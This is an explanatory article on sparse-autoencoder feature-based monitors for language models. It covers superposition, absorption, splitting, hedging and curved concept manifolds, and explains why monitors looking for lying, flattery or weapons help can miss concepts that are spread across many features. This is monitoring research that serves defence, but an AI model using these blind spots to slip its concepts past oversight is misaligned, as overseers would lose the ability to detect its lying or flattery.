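# What feature-based monitors miss: concepts spread across many directions in language models

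## How a monitor reads features, and three ways it can miss a concept

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers who want to know whether a model is lying, or helping someone build a weapon, can read what it writes. They can also examine the long lists of numbers it computes at every step, which often contain information that doesn't appear in the text. A feature-based monitor breaks these numbers down into thousands of components called features, most of which have a short name such as "expressions of regret", and raises an alarm when certain features become active. Developers can then see which features triggered the alarm. However, a concept can be active in the model without activating any feature on the monitor's list.

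### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer, it holds one list of numbers for that token, called the token's activation. In open models of moderate size, the list has a few thousand numbers. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in, so an activation halfway up the stack is a running total of what the earlier layers have computed about the token and the text before it. Monitors often read the activation around this halfway point.

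A direction is a second list of numbers, the same length as the activation, that serves as a set of weights. Multiplying each number in the activation by its weight and adding the products gives a total that measures how far the activation lies along that direction. For example, an activation of (3, 1) and weights of (0.6, 0.8) give a reading of 2.6. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the image of a model adjusting many sliders as it processes an input, with the activation recording all their positions at once.

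The linear representation hypothesis holds that models store concepts in this way. Written out, it says that an activation $x$ is roughly a sum

$$x \approx c_1 v_1 + c_2 v_2 + \dots + c_K v_K$$

in which $v_j$ is the direction for concept $j$ and $c_j$ is how strongly that concept is present. The idea is older than its name. In 2013 researchers noticed that subtracting a network's vector for "queen" from its vector for "king" gave about the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man", as if the network had one direction for gender. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, separate a strong version, on which every concept a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, on which some are. The strong version has counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The weak version is hard to refute and correspondingly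 unhelpful, since evidence about one concept, in one model and at one layer, does not carry over to the next. Anyone building a monitor for lying needs to know about lying, in that model, at that layer.

A space with $n$ dimensions has at most $n$ directions at right angles to one another, and a model with a few thousand dimensions presumably represents far more concepts than that. If concepts are directions, some of them would have to overlap. Storing more concepts than there are dimensions in this way is called superposition. It causes interference, because a reading along one direction also picks up any concepts present along overlapping directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), the work behind the current account, studied small networks trained to compress a long list of values into a shorter one and then recover the original. Superposition is workable because most concepts are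 absent from most tokens, so there is usually little interference.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest possible case, in which two concepts, A and B, each either present (1) or absent (0), share a single number $h = A - B$. This number is positive when only A is present, negative when only B is present, and zero when both or neither are. If zero is read as neither, the scheme fails only when both are present, which happens on one token in ten thousand if each concept appears independently on one token in a hundred. But recovering the concepts this way requires treating positive and negative values of $h$ separately, which a linear function cannot do. The best linear estimate of A from $h$ accounts for only half of the variation in A, however rare A and B become.

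### Inside a sparse autoencoder

Superposition makes the raw numbers hard to read, because each one can help store many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network meant to recover the individual concepts. Engineers collect activations from a very large amount of text and, without specifying which concepts to look for, train the network to turn each activation into a much longer list that is nearly all zeros, then rebuild the original activation from that list. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used a sparse autoencoder to extract readable features from a one-layer language model, and researchers have since built them for much larger models.

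The encoder does the lengthening:

$$z = W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}$$

Each row of the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a direction, so each entry $z_i$ is a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates plus a constant. There are $M$ entries, one for each feature, and $M$ is many times larger than $n$.

Next comes a rule that sets most of the entries to zero. Overlap between directions means that $z_i$ is often a little above zero even when the thing feature $i$ responds to is absent. Early designs kept every positive entry, strays included. Lowering the constant $b_{\text{enc}}$ gets rid of the strays but also understates the genuine readings. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, instead give each feature its own threshold $\theta_i$, which the network learns in training:

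$$f_i = z_i \ \text{ if } z_i > \theta_i, \qquad f_i = 0 \ \text{ otherwise}$$

Here $f_i$ is the final value of feature $i$, and the feature "fires" when $f_i$ is above zero. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on activations from GPT-4. It used a top-k rule, which keeps the $k$ largest entries of $z$ and sets the rest to zero. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) applies this limit across a batch of tokens, so one token can use more features than another while the average number per token stays fixed.

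Both rules discard information before it reaches the monitor. A threshold sets a reading just below $\theta_i$ to zero, the same as no reading at all. Under top-k, a feature can fire on one token and be zero on another with the same $z_i$, because other features were stronger on the second token.

The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the features that fired:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots + f_M d_M$$

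Each $d_i$ is the direction that feature $i$ contributes when it fires. It need not match the encoder's row for the same feature, so a feature can detect along one direction and rebuild along a slightly different one. The rebuilt version $\hat{x}$ is never perfect, and the difference $e = x - \hat{x}$ is the reconstruction error. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studies this error directly.

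Training adjusts all these weights to make a single quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f)$$

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. $S(f)$ is a sparsity penalty, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of active features. In the early designs, $S$ was the sum of the feature values, which also shrinks those values. The threshold design penalises the number of active features, whatever their strength. The top-k design needs no penalty because $k$ fixes how many features are active.

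L0 is the average number of features active on a token. A sparse autoencoder with an L0 of 50 uses an average of 50 features per token, out of perhaps tens of thousands. A lower L0 gives a person fewer features to read but usually makes the reconstruction worse.

The loss has no term for lying, refusal or anything else a safety team might want to detect. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that the loss rewards reconstruction and sparsity, not the recovery of any particular structure. Leaving out a concept that shifts the activation only slightly adds little to the squared error, however dangerous the concept is, so training puts little pressure on the autoencoder to learn a feature for it.

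Features come out of training as numbers without names, and there are far too many for people to name by hand, so a language model names them. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) run the model under study over ten million tokens and record where each feature fires. For each feature, they show a language model forty passages of 32 tokens, with the firing tokens marked, and ask for a short description. They score the description by having a language model use it to predict which of a new set of passages make the feature fire.

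A feature's label depends on which passages are used to write it. Passages on which the feature fires most strongly tend to produce a precise description that misses the weaker cases, while a sample from the whole range can produce one too broad to mean much. Gao and colleagues cite an example of an over-broad label: a feature fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", and the description "stop" scores well even though the feature does not fire on most uses of the word. Even an accurate label may fail to single out its feature. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, points out that many features can fit the same few words, and that the usual scoring does not penalise this. An automatic label is best treated as a guess about when a feature fires, including when a monitor relies on it.

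### From features to an alarm

The simplest feature-based monitor tracks one feature and raises an alarm when its value passes a set level. It takes little compute and is easy to explain, but its accuracy depends entirely on that feature. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) advises against triggering any automatic action from such a reading, or from its absence, and recommends using it only to send cases for closer review.

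A team can cover more of a concept by searching the feature labels for everything related to it and monitoring all the matches as a group. The monitor may raise an alarm when any one of these features fires, or only when certain combinations do. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, describe a small decision tree for screening prompts about biological weapons. It uses three features, which respond to dangerous pathogens, to making something airborne and to keeping a pathogen viable, so a person can check the whole tree at a glance. But when people choose the group by label, they miss relevant features that have unhelpful labels.

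In the remaining design, labeled examples determine which features the monitor uses. People sort prompts into those that contain the concept and those that do not, and a classifier learns a weight for each feature. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) rank the features by how much their average value differs between the two sets and keep the top $k$ (16 in one version, 128 in another). They then fit a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of those features into a probability. They read the features on the last token of the prompt. Other designs use each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt, which catches brief signals but also gives the classifier many more accidental patterns to learn.

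Someone still has to choose the score that triggers the alarm. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which uses 900 harmful and 900 harmless prompts, sets this threshold so that at most 5% of harmless prompts cause a false alarm. A 5% false-alarm rate is reasonable for an experiment but too high for a busy service. If one prompt in ten thousand is harmful, that rate produces about 500 false alarms for every harmful prompt.

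A linear probe does not use the sparse autoencoder. It is the same kind of classifier fitted to the raw activation, so its score is $w \cdot x + b$ for some learned direction $w$. Researchers first used probes to find out what information a layer holds, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how researchers turned them into working safety monitors. A probe needs labelled examples of a concept chosen in advance, and its score doesn't show why it raised an alarm. The best argument for using a feature set is that it can suggest concepts before anyone has chosen what to look for, which has little to do with how well features detect a concept already chosen.

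Probes are the natural standard for judging feature-based monitors, but they are imperfect. A probe can succeed by detecting something that only occurs alongside the concept, or information that the model holds but never uses. It can also miss a concept that is present, as in the example where two concepts share one number.

Researchers use the AUC to compare detectors without choosing an alarm level. It is the chance that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose two positives score 0.9 and 0.4, and three negatives score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The positive scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1. Because the AUC averages over all alarm levels, a detector can have a high AUC and still miss many positives at the strict level a real service would need.

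### The coverage gap

The coverage gap is the part of a concept or behaviour that a feature-based monitor cannot detect. It is specific to a monitor, its feature set and the layer it reads. If the model does not represent the concept at that layer, the miss is not a coverage gap, because no detector placed there could find the concept.

A little algebra shows where the missing part can be. Suppose a linear probe reads the concept along direction $w$. The activation equals its rebuilt version plus the reconstruction error, so

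$$w \cdot x \;=\; w \cdot b_{\text{dec}} \;+\; \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i) \;+\; w \cdot e$$

The term with $b_{\text{dec}}$ is constant. The sum contains one contribution from each feature that fired, and $w \cdot e$ is the contribution from whatever the sparse autoencoder failed to reconstruct. So if the probe's reading rises when the concept appears, the rise must come from the features or the error.

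The rise in a probe's reading may come almost entirely from the reconstruction error. Suppose a tutoring service wants to know when the user is a young child. The model detects this, and a probe's reading rises by 2.0 when it does. But the service's sparse autoencoder was trained on general web text, which young children rarely write, and none of its features responds to them. The features contribute 0.1 of the rise, and the reconstruction error contributes the other 1.9. The monitor's builders won't find the concept by searching the feature labels, because it is missing from the feature set, and even a classifier with access to every feature gets little information about it.

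In other cases the concept is distributed, meaning that many features each carry a little of the signal. Suppose flattery slightly raises a hundred features, such as one for agreement at the start of a reply, one for praise of plans, and one for softened corrections. All of them also fire on plenty of honest text. Suppose too that flattery raises each feature by 0.3 standard deviations, and that the features vary independently and are normally distributed across passages. A detector built on any one feature then has an AUC of about 0.58. Adding up all hundred multiplies the shift by 100 but the standard deviation by only 10, so the sum shifts by 3 standard deviations and the AUC rises to about 0.98. Real features are zero most of the time and seldom independent, so real numbers would differ. Still, a monitor that checks the hundred features one by one can find nothing unusual in any of them,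 even when their sum reveals flattery.

Finally, one feature may carry the concept but have the wrong label or fail to fire in some contexts. Suppose a feature tracks refusals, but its automatic label is "legal disclaimers" because the passages used to generate the label happened to come from cautious answers about tax. A developer who searches for "refusal" won't find it. A colleague finds it by testing, but discovers that it fires when the model refuses in conversation and stays at zero when the model refuses in a code comment. In code comments, the signal is elsewhere, perhaps in the reconstruction error or in a more specialised feature that has taken it over, a pattern known as absorption. A feature at zero is therefore weak evidence that the concept is absent, a point Lamsiyah and colleagues also make.

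These causes can occur together, and they are hard to tell apart from outside because in each case the monitor doesn't flag the concept. But they need different fixes. When the concept sits in the reconstruction error, the feature set has to change, for instance by adding features or by training on text in which the concept is common. If that isn't possible, the monitor can read the error as well. Bricken and colleagues tried both with their bioweapons classifiers. They added biology text to the training data and gave the classifier a score computed from the error alongside the features. When the concept is distributed, the information is already present, and the monitor needs a way to combine it, either a classifier over many features or a linear probe. Adding features may make this problem worse by splitting the concept further. A mislabeled feature only needs a better label. If a feature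 fires on only some instances of the concept, it needs to be tested on known examples from many contexts to find out which features fire in its place.

A team with labelled examples can get a fair idea of which repair it needs by comparing a linear probe, a classifier over all the features and the best single feature. If only the probe works, the signal is probably in the reconstruction error. If the classifier also works but no single feature does, the concept is distributed. If one feature works well and the monitor still missed the concept, the label is the first thing to check. If that feature works well in some contexts and badly in others, it doesn't always fire when the concept is present. If the probe fails too, the concept may be absent from that layer, or the model may store it in a form that no linear probe can read.

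## Why concepts get spread: theory and models with known answers

Nobody has the true list of a trained language model's concepts, so researchers can't check a feature set against it. Instead, they use mathematics and synthetic activations, which are lists of numbers they build from concept directions they chose. They train a sparse autoencoder on these activations and check whether it finds the chosen directions.

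### The cost of spreading a signal

Take 36 features whose directions are at right angles to one another, and a concept whose direction $u$ gives each of them an equal share:

$$u = \tfrac{1}{6}\,(d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_{36})$$

Dividing by 6 makes $u$ one unit long. When the concept appears with strength 6, it adds $6u$ to the activation, which is simply $d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_{36}$. Each feature's reading therefore rises by 1, while a linear probe along $u$ rises by 6. Everything else the model is representing adds noise, here with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. If every alarm goes off at 3, the probe detects the concept 99.9% of the time, with false alarms on 0.1% of other tokens. One feature detects it about 2% of the time. An alarm on any of the 36 detects about 56%, with about 5% false alarms. The same arithmetic works for other numbers of features:

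| Features sharing the concept | Rise in each reading | One feature detects | Any feature detects | False alarms (any feature) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 3 | 50% | 94% | 0.5% |
| 36 | 1 | 2% | 56% | 5% |
| 100 | 0.6 | 0.8% | 56% | 13% |

This illustrative calculation assumes equal shares, perpendicular features, independent and normally distributed noise, and a probe whose direction is exactly $u$. With unequal shares the strongest feature would do better than 2%, and a probe fitted to a few dozen examples would do worse than 99.9%. The 36 readings sum to six times the probe's reading, so a classifier that gets the raw readings and weights them equally matches the probe.

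A classifier usually gets only the readings that pass the autoencoder's own threshold. Suppose that threshold is also 3. Then none of the 36 features fires on 44% of the tokens that contain the concept, and a classifier can't detect the concept from them on those tokens. On average, the features carry about 0.4 of the 6-unit rise in the probe's reading, and the other 5.6 units go into the reconstruction error. A concept spread thinly across many features can therefore disappear almost completely from the feature values.

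However, the example assumes the sharing, and ordinary training would tend to undo it. A single feature along $u$ would remove most of the squared error that the concept causes while adding one active unit, so an autoencoder would probably learn that feature if the concept appeared often enough in its training data. Explaining why concepts get spread therefore requires finding conditions under which spreading lowers the loss.

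### Splitting and absorption

Hierarchy is one such condition. Algebra and geometry are both branches of mathematics, and a model may represent a sentence about algebra with one direction for mathematics and another for algebra. A small autoencoder may have room only for a "mathematics" feature. A larger one can have a feature for each branch, which reconstructs sentences about that branch more accurately and still uses one active unit. *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) described this effect, known as feature splitting. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that splits into features for commas, periods and question marks, with no feature left for punctuation in general.

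Splitting alone does limited harm to a monitor. If the pieces are few and have sensible labels, a developer can monitor all of them. Absorption is harder to notice because the general feature is still there and appears to work.

It follows from a short piece of arithmetic. Let $p$ be a general concept and $c$ what distinguishes a special case of it, with $p$ and $c$ perpendicular directions of length 1. An ordinary instance of the concept produces the activation $p$, and the special case produces $p + c$. One possible feature set is $\{p,\ c\}$, which needs two active features to rebuild the special case. Another is $\{p,\ (p+c)/\sqrt{2}\}$, which needs only one, because

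$$p + c = \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{p+c}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Both sets rebuild every activation perfectly, so the choice between them depends on the sparsity penalty, which is lower for the second set. If the penalty counts active features, the second set uses one fewer for every special case. If it adds up feature values, as the early designs did, the penalty for the special case is 2 with the first set and about 1.41 with the second.

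To get this saving, the $p$ feature has to stay at zero on the special case. An encoder row of $p - c$ achieves this, since it gives 1 on $p$ and 0 on $p + c$. The feature's decoder direction is still $p$, so looking at the decoder alone doesn't reveal the exception. Suppose $p$ is threatening language and $c$ marks blackmail. The threat feature then fires on every threat except blackmail, whereas a probe along $p$ gives 1 on blackmail and other threats alike.

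Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named the effect and first reproduced it with four concepts in 50 dimensions. When the four concepts appeared independently, a sparse autoencoder with four features recovered all of them. The team then made the second concept appear only when the first did, changing nothing else. The first feature stopped firing whenever both concepts were present, and the second feature's decoder direction became a mixture of the two. The other two features stayed correct.

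They then looked for absorption in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, using the sparse autoencoders that Google DeepMind had published for it. The task was to identify a word's first letter, which always has a known answer. One feature looked like a detector for words starting with S. Its F1 score was 0.81 (F1 combines the share of cases a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect). It did not fire on "short", but a feature for that specific word did. This second feature was only about a fifth as well aligned with a linear probe for S, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it supplied a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Setting it to zero sharply reduced the model's preference for the right letter, but had no significant effect when the researchers first removed the probe's direction from the feature. The reduction therefore came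 from the feature's "starts with S" component.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser ones. Their count is probably too low because it includes only cases in which the main features didn't activate at all and one other feature clearly dominated. They also found splitting. One autoencoder had separate features for lowercase and uppercase L, and sparser autoencoders split letters more often. First letters are an unusually tidy hierarchy, though, since every instance of "short" starts with S. These results don't establish whether a concept like deception breaks up into special cases as neatly.

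The original measure set features to zero and checked how the model's answer changed. This stopped working beyond layer 17 because by then the model had moved the spelling information to another token. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes how Karvonen and colleagues replaced that step with a direct measure of how much each feature contributes to the probe's reading, which works at any layer. Later researchers tried building the hierarchy into the feature set, as in *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026).

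Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, derive absorption without a sparsity penalty in the loss. They consider parent concepts that are present exactly when at least one of their special cases is. They prove that if an encoder can give each parent a feature, it can also move one special case into a separate feature. For example, a "dog" feature might cover three breeds while border collies have a feature of their own. They connect such arrangements to points where training can get stuck because changing only the encoder or only the decoder brings no improvement. The theorem shows that these arrangements are possible, but not how often training ends up in one.

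Sparsity can also push the other way and merge special cases. Suppose $m$ special cases of a concept are present at once and each adds a distinctive part of size $\alpha$. Giving each its own feature costs $\lambda m$ in sparsity penalty and leaves no error. A single shared feature costs only $\lambda$, but it leaves an error of $\alpha^2$ for each special case. The totals are equal when

$$\lambda = \frac{\alpha^2 m}{m-1}$$

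*HiPACE* (2026) derives this threshold and calls what happens above it absorption, where the shared feature gives a lower loss. The threshold is $2\alpha^2$ with two special cases and falls towards $\alpha^2$ with many. Unlike when a parent feature fails to fire, a monitor can still detect the general concept here, but the feature set lacks what distinguishes the special cases.

An autoencoder with too few features has a related problem called hedging, which *Feature Hedging* (2025) demonstrates with two concepts and a single feature. The second concept appears in a fifth of the cases where the first does, and never without it. The feature tilts from the first concept towards the second by about a quarter, because the mixture gives a smaller squared error. A stronger sparsity penalty does not help, since the tilt never makes the feature fire more often. If the two concepts appear together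 less often than chance, the feature tilts away from the second, which weakens its activation on the rare tokens that contain both. The obvious remedy is to add features, but Chanin and colleagues saw absorption increase with width.

### Recovering known concepts

The hierarchy examples are deliberately small. Larger synthetic tests measure how many concepts from a long list an autoencoder finds, and the results vary greatly.

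Tang and colleagues built a model with known answers, using 1,000 concepts in 768 dimensions, and autoencoders with 16,000 features. Each concept was absent from at least 99% of samples. They counted a concept as recovered if the cosine between its direction and some feature's direction exceeded 0.95. A cosine of 1 means two directions are the same, and 0 means they are perpendicular. The top-k and BatchTopK designs each recovered about 85% of the concepts. The early penalty-based design and the threshold design recovered none, and the cosines of their best matches averaged 0.21 and 0.24.

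*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) packed 3,200 concepts into 100 dimensions, with about 20 present at a time, and gave the autoencoders the correct number of features and the correct L0. BatchTopK, the threshold design and the nested Matryoshka design explained 67 to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the concepts. Plain top-k recovered nearly all of them in the paper's "constant" version of the test.

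BatchTopK did well in one test and failed in the other. The obvious difference is crowding, with 1.3 concepts per dimension in the first test and 32 in the second, but the tests also differ in other ways. The sparsity setting matters too. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite an experiment with 128 concepts in which top-k recovery fell from 98.4% to 23.4% when the number of active features rose from 20 to 50.

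The variance figures in the second test suggest that reconstruction quality, a common measure of feature sets, can be misleading. An autoencoder can rebuild most of an activation using directions that correspond to none of the concepts behind it. Tang and colleagues show that this can happen even if every concept is a direction, because the equations for perfect reconstruction have many solutions once there are more features than concepts, and some of these solutions match no concept. The rebuilt activation may still contain a concept's signal, but as a mixture of features that each respond to several other things.

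*SynthSAEBench* (2026) generates more realistic data, with hierarchy, correlation and overlapping directions. One of its scores compares each feature's direction with the true concept directions. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) applies the benchmark to 16,384 concepts and also scores whether each feature fires when its best-matching concept is present. Absorption shows why both scores are useful. In the earlier example, if blackmail makes up a fifth of all threats, the threat feature matches its concept's direction perfectly but still misses 20% of threats.

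### Concepts on curved surfaces

Some concepts vary continuously rather than coming in separate cases. Time of day, for example, changes smoothly and returns to where it started, so a model might represent it as a position on a circle. A circle needs two dimensions, and two perpendicular directions would be enough if feature values could be negative. Because they can't, two such features reach only a quarter of a circle centred on zero. Covering the whole circle takes at least three features, and in practice autoencoders often use many more.

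Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained small autoencoders on points from a circle, giving them different numbers of features, such as 4, 8 and 24. The features divided the circle into arcs, and each fired only on its own arc. Adding features kept lowering the loss slightly until there were dozens. (A manifold, in their title, is a smooth surface that may be curved.)

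Their concern is that these small gains could use up features that would otherwise go to rare concepts. Suppose the frequency of the $i$-th most common concept is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss on each curved concept falls as $n^{-\beta}$ when it gets $n$ features. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the number of concepts that receive any feature at all grows only as

$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

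where $N$ is the total number of features. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, ten times as many features would cover only about 5.4 times as many concepts. In one simulation, the most common concept was curved and all the others were simply present or absent. An autoencoder with 100 million features found 3 million concepts.

Whether this happens in real models depends on the shape of the concepts in them, which Michaud and colleagues do not claim to know. They also found evidence that it might not happen. When the points varied in distance from the centre as well as in angle, the autoencoders stopped dividing the surface into small pieces and the loss levelled off early. If real concepts vary in strength like this, extra features may be available to represent rare concepts.

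Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, set out what it would mean for an autoencoder to represent a curved concept well. They start from an additive mixture of manifolds:

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} g_i(t_i)$$

Here $S$ is the small set of concepts present on a token, $t_i$ is the value of concept $i$ (the hour, for instance), and $g_i(t_i)$ traces a curve or surface as that value changes. If every surface is a straight ray from zero, this is the linear representation hypothesis. The paper treats the mixture as a case that can be analysed exactly, without claiming that language models must follow it.

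Subspace capture is their standard for success. An autoencoder captures a surface if a small fixed group of features, no larger than the number of dimensions the surface occupies, rebuilds every point on it to within a chosen error $\varepsilon$. In symbols, there is a group $G$ such that

$$\Big\lVert x - \sum_{i \in G} f_i(x)\, d_i \Big\rVert \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \text{ on the surface}$$

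For a monitor this would be a convenient arrangement, because the same few features would be responsible for the concept whatever its value.

Their theorem gives conditions that guarantee capture. The surface must lie in a flat subspace of $q$ dimensions, and the feature set must contain $q$ features whose directions span exactly that subspace. The cosine between any two features in the whole set, ignoring its sign, must be below $1/(2q-1)$. The reconstruction error must also be small. Under these conditions, an idealised procedure for choosing feature values captures the surface with an error proportional to the reconstruction error.

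These conditions are hard to meet. The limit on overlap is 1/3 for a circle, where $q$ is 2, and 1/7 for a surface in four dimensions. The two features in the absorption example have a cosine of about 0.71, so one absorbed pair anywhere in the feature set breaks the guarantee. The theorem also assumes that suitable features exist, and leaves open whether training would produce them. It applies to points on one surface, whereas the activation in the mixture is a sum of points from several surfaces.

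The idealised procedure also differs from a real encoder. It picks features one at a time, each time choosing the one that best fits what remains of the activation. A real encoder computes all its feature values at once and can easily choose worse features. The proof also allows negative feature values, which an ordinary autoencoder does not, so an ordinary autoencoder would need more than the proof's two features to represent a circle. The theorem is best read as describing what would be possible with a very good feature set.

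When capture doesn't occur, the features tile the surface, each firing on part of it. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two forms of tiling, shattering and dilution. In shattering, the parts barely overlap, so moving along the surface switches one feature off and another on. A clock represented by one feature per hour would be shattered. In dilution, several features fire at every point, the active group changes gradually along the surface, and many features are redundant. The 36-feature example is an extreme case of dilution in which the whole group shares the signal at once.

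Capture and shattering leave different patterns of activity, which the team measures by checking whether two features tend to fire together after accounting for the activity of all the others. The links within a group are mostly positive under capture, because the same features fire everywhere on the surface, and mostly negative under shattering, because when one feature fires the others are unlikely to. Dilution produces a mix of positive and negative links, which makes the group harder to distinguish from the other features.

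### The synthetic manifold test

To study these regimes in data with a known structure, Bhalla and colleagues made 48 surfaces, six variants of each of eight shapes: circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. They placed the surfaces at random orientations in a 128-dimensional space and scaled them to the same average size so that large shapes would not dominate training. Each test sample was the sum of points from four surfaces, with almost no noise. The team trained top-k autoencoders with 512 features, varying the number of active features from 3 to 25.

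To score an autoencoder, they chose a few features for each surface, roughly as many as the surface has dimensions, and measured how much of its contribution those features alone could rebuild. The score peaked at about four active features. With fewer, unrelated surfaces shared features and each surface was split among several groups. With many more, redundant features fired at every point and each became less specific. As the number of active features rose, the regimes appeared in the expected order, with shattering first, then capture, then dilution.

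The peak, at four active features, is too low for full capture. The eight shapes occupy 21 dimensions in total, counting a line segment as one, so four shapes need between ten and eleven active features on average. With only four active, each shape gets one, and one feature cannot rebuild an arbitrary point on a sphere. The peak is therefore the best compromise among the settings tested, and most of the shapes cannot meet the strict definition there. The links between features formed the clearest groups at a higher setting, between about 8 and 16 active features.

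The test is also fairly easy. By the same count, all 48 surfaces together need 126 of the 128 available dimensions, so the test involves no superposition in the team's sense. A language model is presumably much harder. When the team applied the same score to Llama 3.1 8B, they found dilution.

### Scattered signals and lost ones

Splitting, absorption and tiling can all leave the reconstruction perfect, in which case the features still contain everything a linear probe reads. In the absorption example, the special-case feature has a value of $\sqrt{2}$ and supplies the 1 unit of $p$ that the silent feature does not. Similarly, in the synthetic test, the team could rebuild the curved surfaces from groups of linked features even when the autoencoder was outside the capture regime.

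Developers still have to know which features a monitor should add up. Suppose they fit two detectors for threats using examples that include no blackmail. A linear probe learns the direction $p$ and later reads 1 on blackmail. A classifier over the features learns to rely on the feature for threats, which does not fire on blackmail. It gives no weight to the special-case feature, because that feature never fired in the examples. The classifier therefore misses blackmail, even though the feature values contain the information needed to detect it.

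Other mechanisms do lose information. A threshold can set 36 weak readings to zero, a shared feature can erase the differences between special cases, and a rare concept may never get a feature because common curved concepts use up the available ones.

Even with every feature available, the way a monitor combines them limits what it can detect. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyze this limit in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, for autoencoders in which each feature fires independently of the others. They treat a concept as a set of points. One feature can separate these points from all others only if a single flat boundary fits between the two groups. Requiring several features to fire together can work even without such a boundary, as long as no other point lies inside or on the edge of the concept's convex hull, the smallest convex region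 that contains its points.

Suppose the days of the week lie in order around a circle. One feature can pick out the weekend, because a straight line separates Saturday and Sunday from the other days. No single feature can pick out Monday, Wednesday and Friday, but three features can if all three must fire. These results describe features that could exist, but training may not find them.

Spreading is also an advantage for some concepts. Suppose a model stores temperature along a straight line and a monitor has to flag readings that are dangerously cold or dangerously hot. The safe temperatures lie in between, so a linear probe fails, and so does any set of features that must all fire together. Two features, one for each end of the line, work if the monitor flags a reading when either fires.

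## Concepts traced in trained language models

Researchers can't list every concept in a trained model, but they can pick one, such as the temperature mentioned in a sentence, vary its value, and record how the activations and features change.

### Days, years and colours in Llama

Bhalla and colleagues traced nine concepts in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 4,096 numbers in each activation. For most concepts, they wrote a sentence with a blank, such as one giving the temperature outside, filled the blank with many values, and recorded the activation on the last token at layer 19. They plotted these activations using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. Temperatures formed a line, days of the week a circle, and years a helix. Colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue varying around it.

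In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues described circles that represent the days of the week and the months of the year. These became researchers' standard examples of concepts that need more than one direction.

Bhalla and colleagues also moved activations along the shapes to test whether the shapes affect what the model writes. For temperature, they divided the range into bins and started from a prompt near the middle. They shifted the prompt's activation in small steps from one bin's average position to the next, recording the probability that the model would continue with words such as "freezing", "chilly" or "hot". The probabilities changed smoothly along the way, so position on the shape affects the output. Because the test used only raw activations, the shape is not an artifact of an autoencoder.

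The team then trained sparse autoencoders of five designs on the same layer: the early penalty-based design, the threshold design, top-k, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. Each had either 32,768 or 65,536 features, and the main analysis kept only the autoencoders that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each concept, the researchers built up a group of features one at a time, always adding the feature that explained the most remaining variation. A well-matched feature set would need only about three features for the circle of weekdays. Averaged over concepts and designs, the variance explained levelled off only when the number of features in the group was well beyond the number of dimensions the shape occupies. The synthetic tests produced the same dilution when too many features were active. Some concepts may have fared much better than others.

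The individual features were still fairly easy to interpret. To represent years, most of the autoencoders learned some features that fire on a particular final digit and others that fire on a particular decade. A monitor looking for 1987 would need one of each, because a feature for a final 7 also fires on 1977 and 1997. For days of the week, different features responded most strongly to different days. One of these might be enough to detect Saturdays, but a monitor for any day of the week would need the whole set. A person reading one feature's label would have no reason to suspect that the others exist.

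These results all come from short, uniform prompts. The sentences about years differ only in the year, which makes the shape easy to see but doesn't show how it would look in ordinary text, where the model is representing many other things along with the date.

### Grouping features by when they fire

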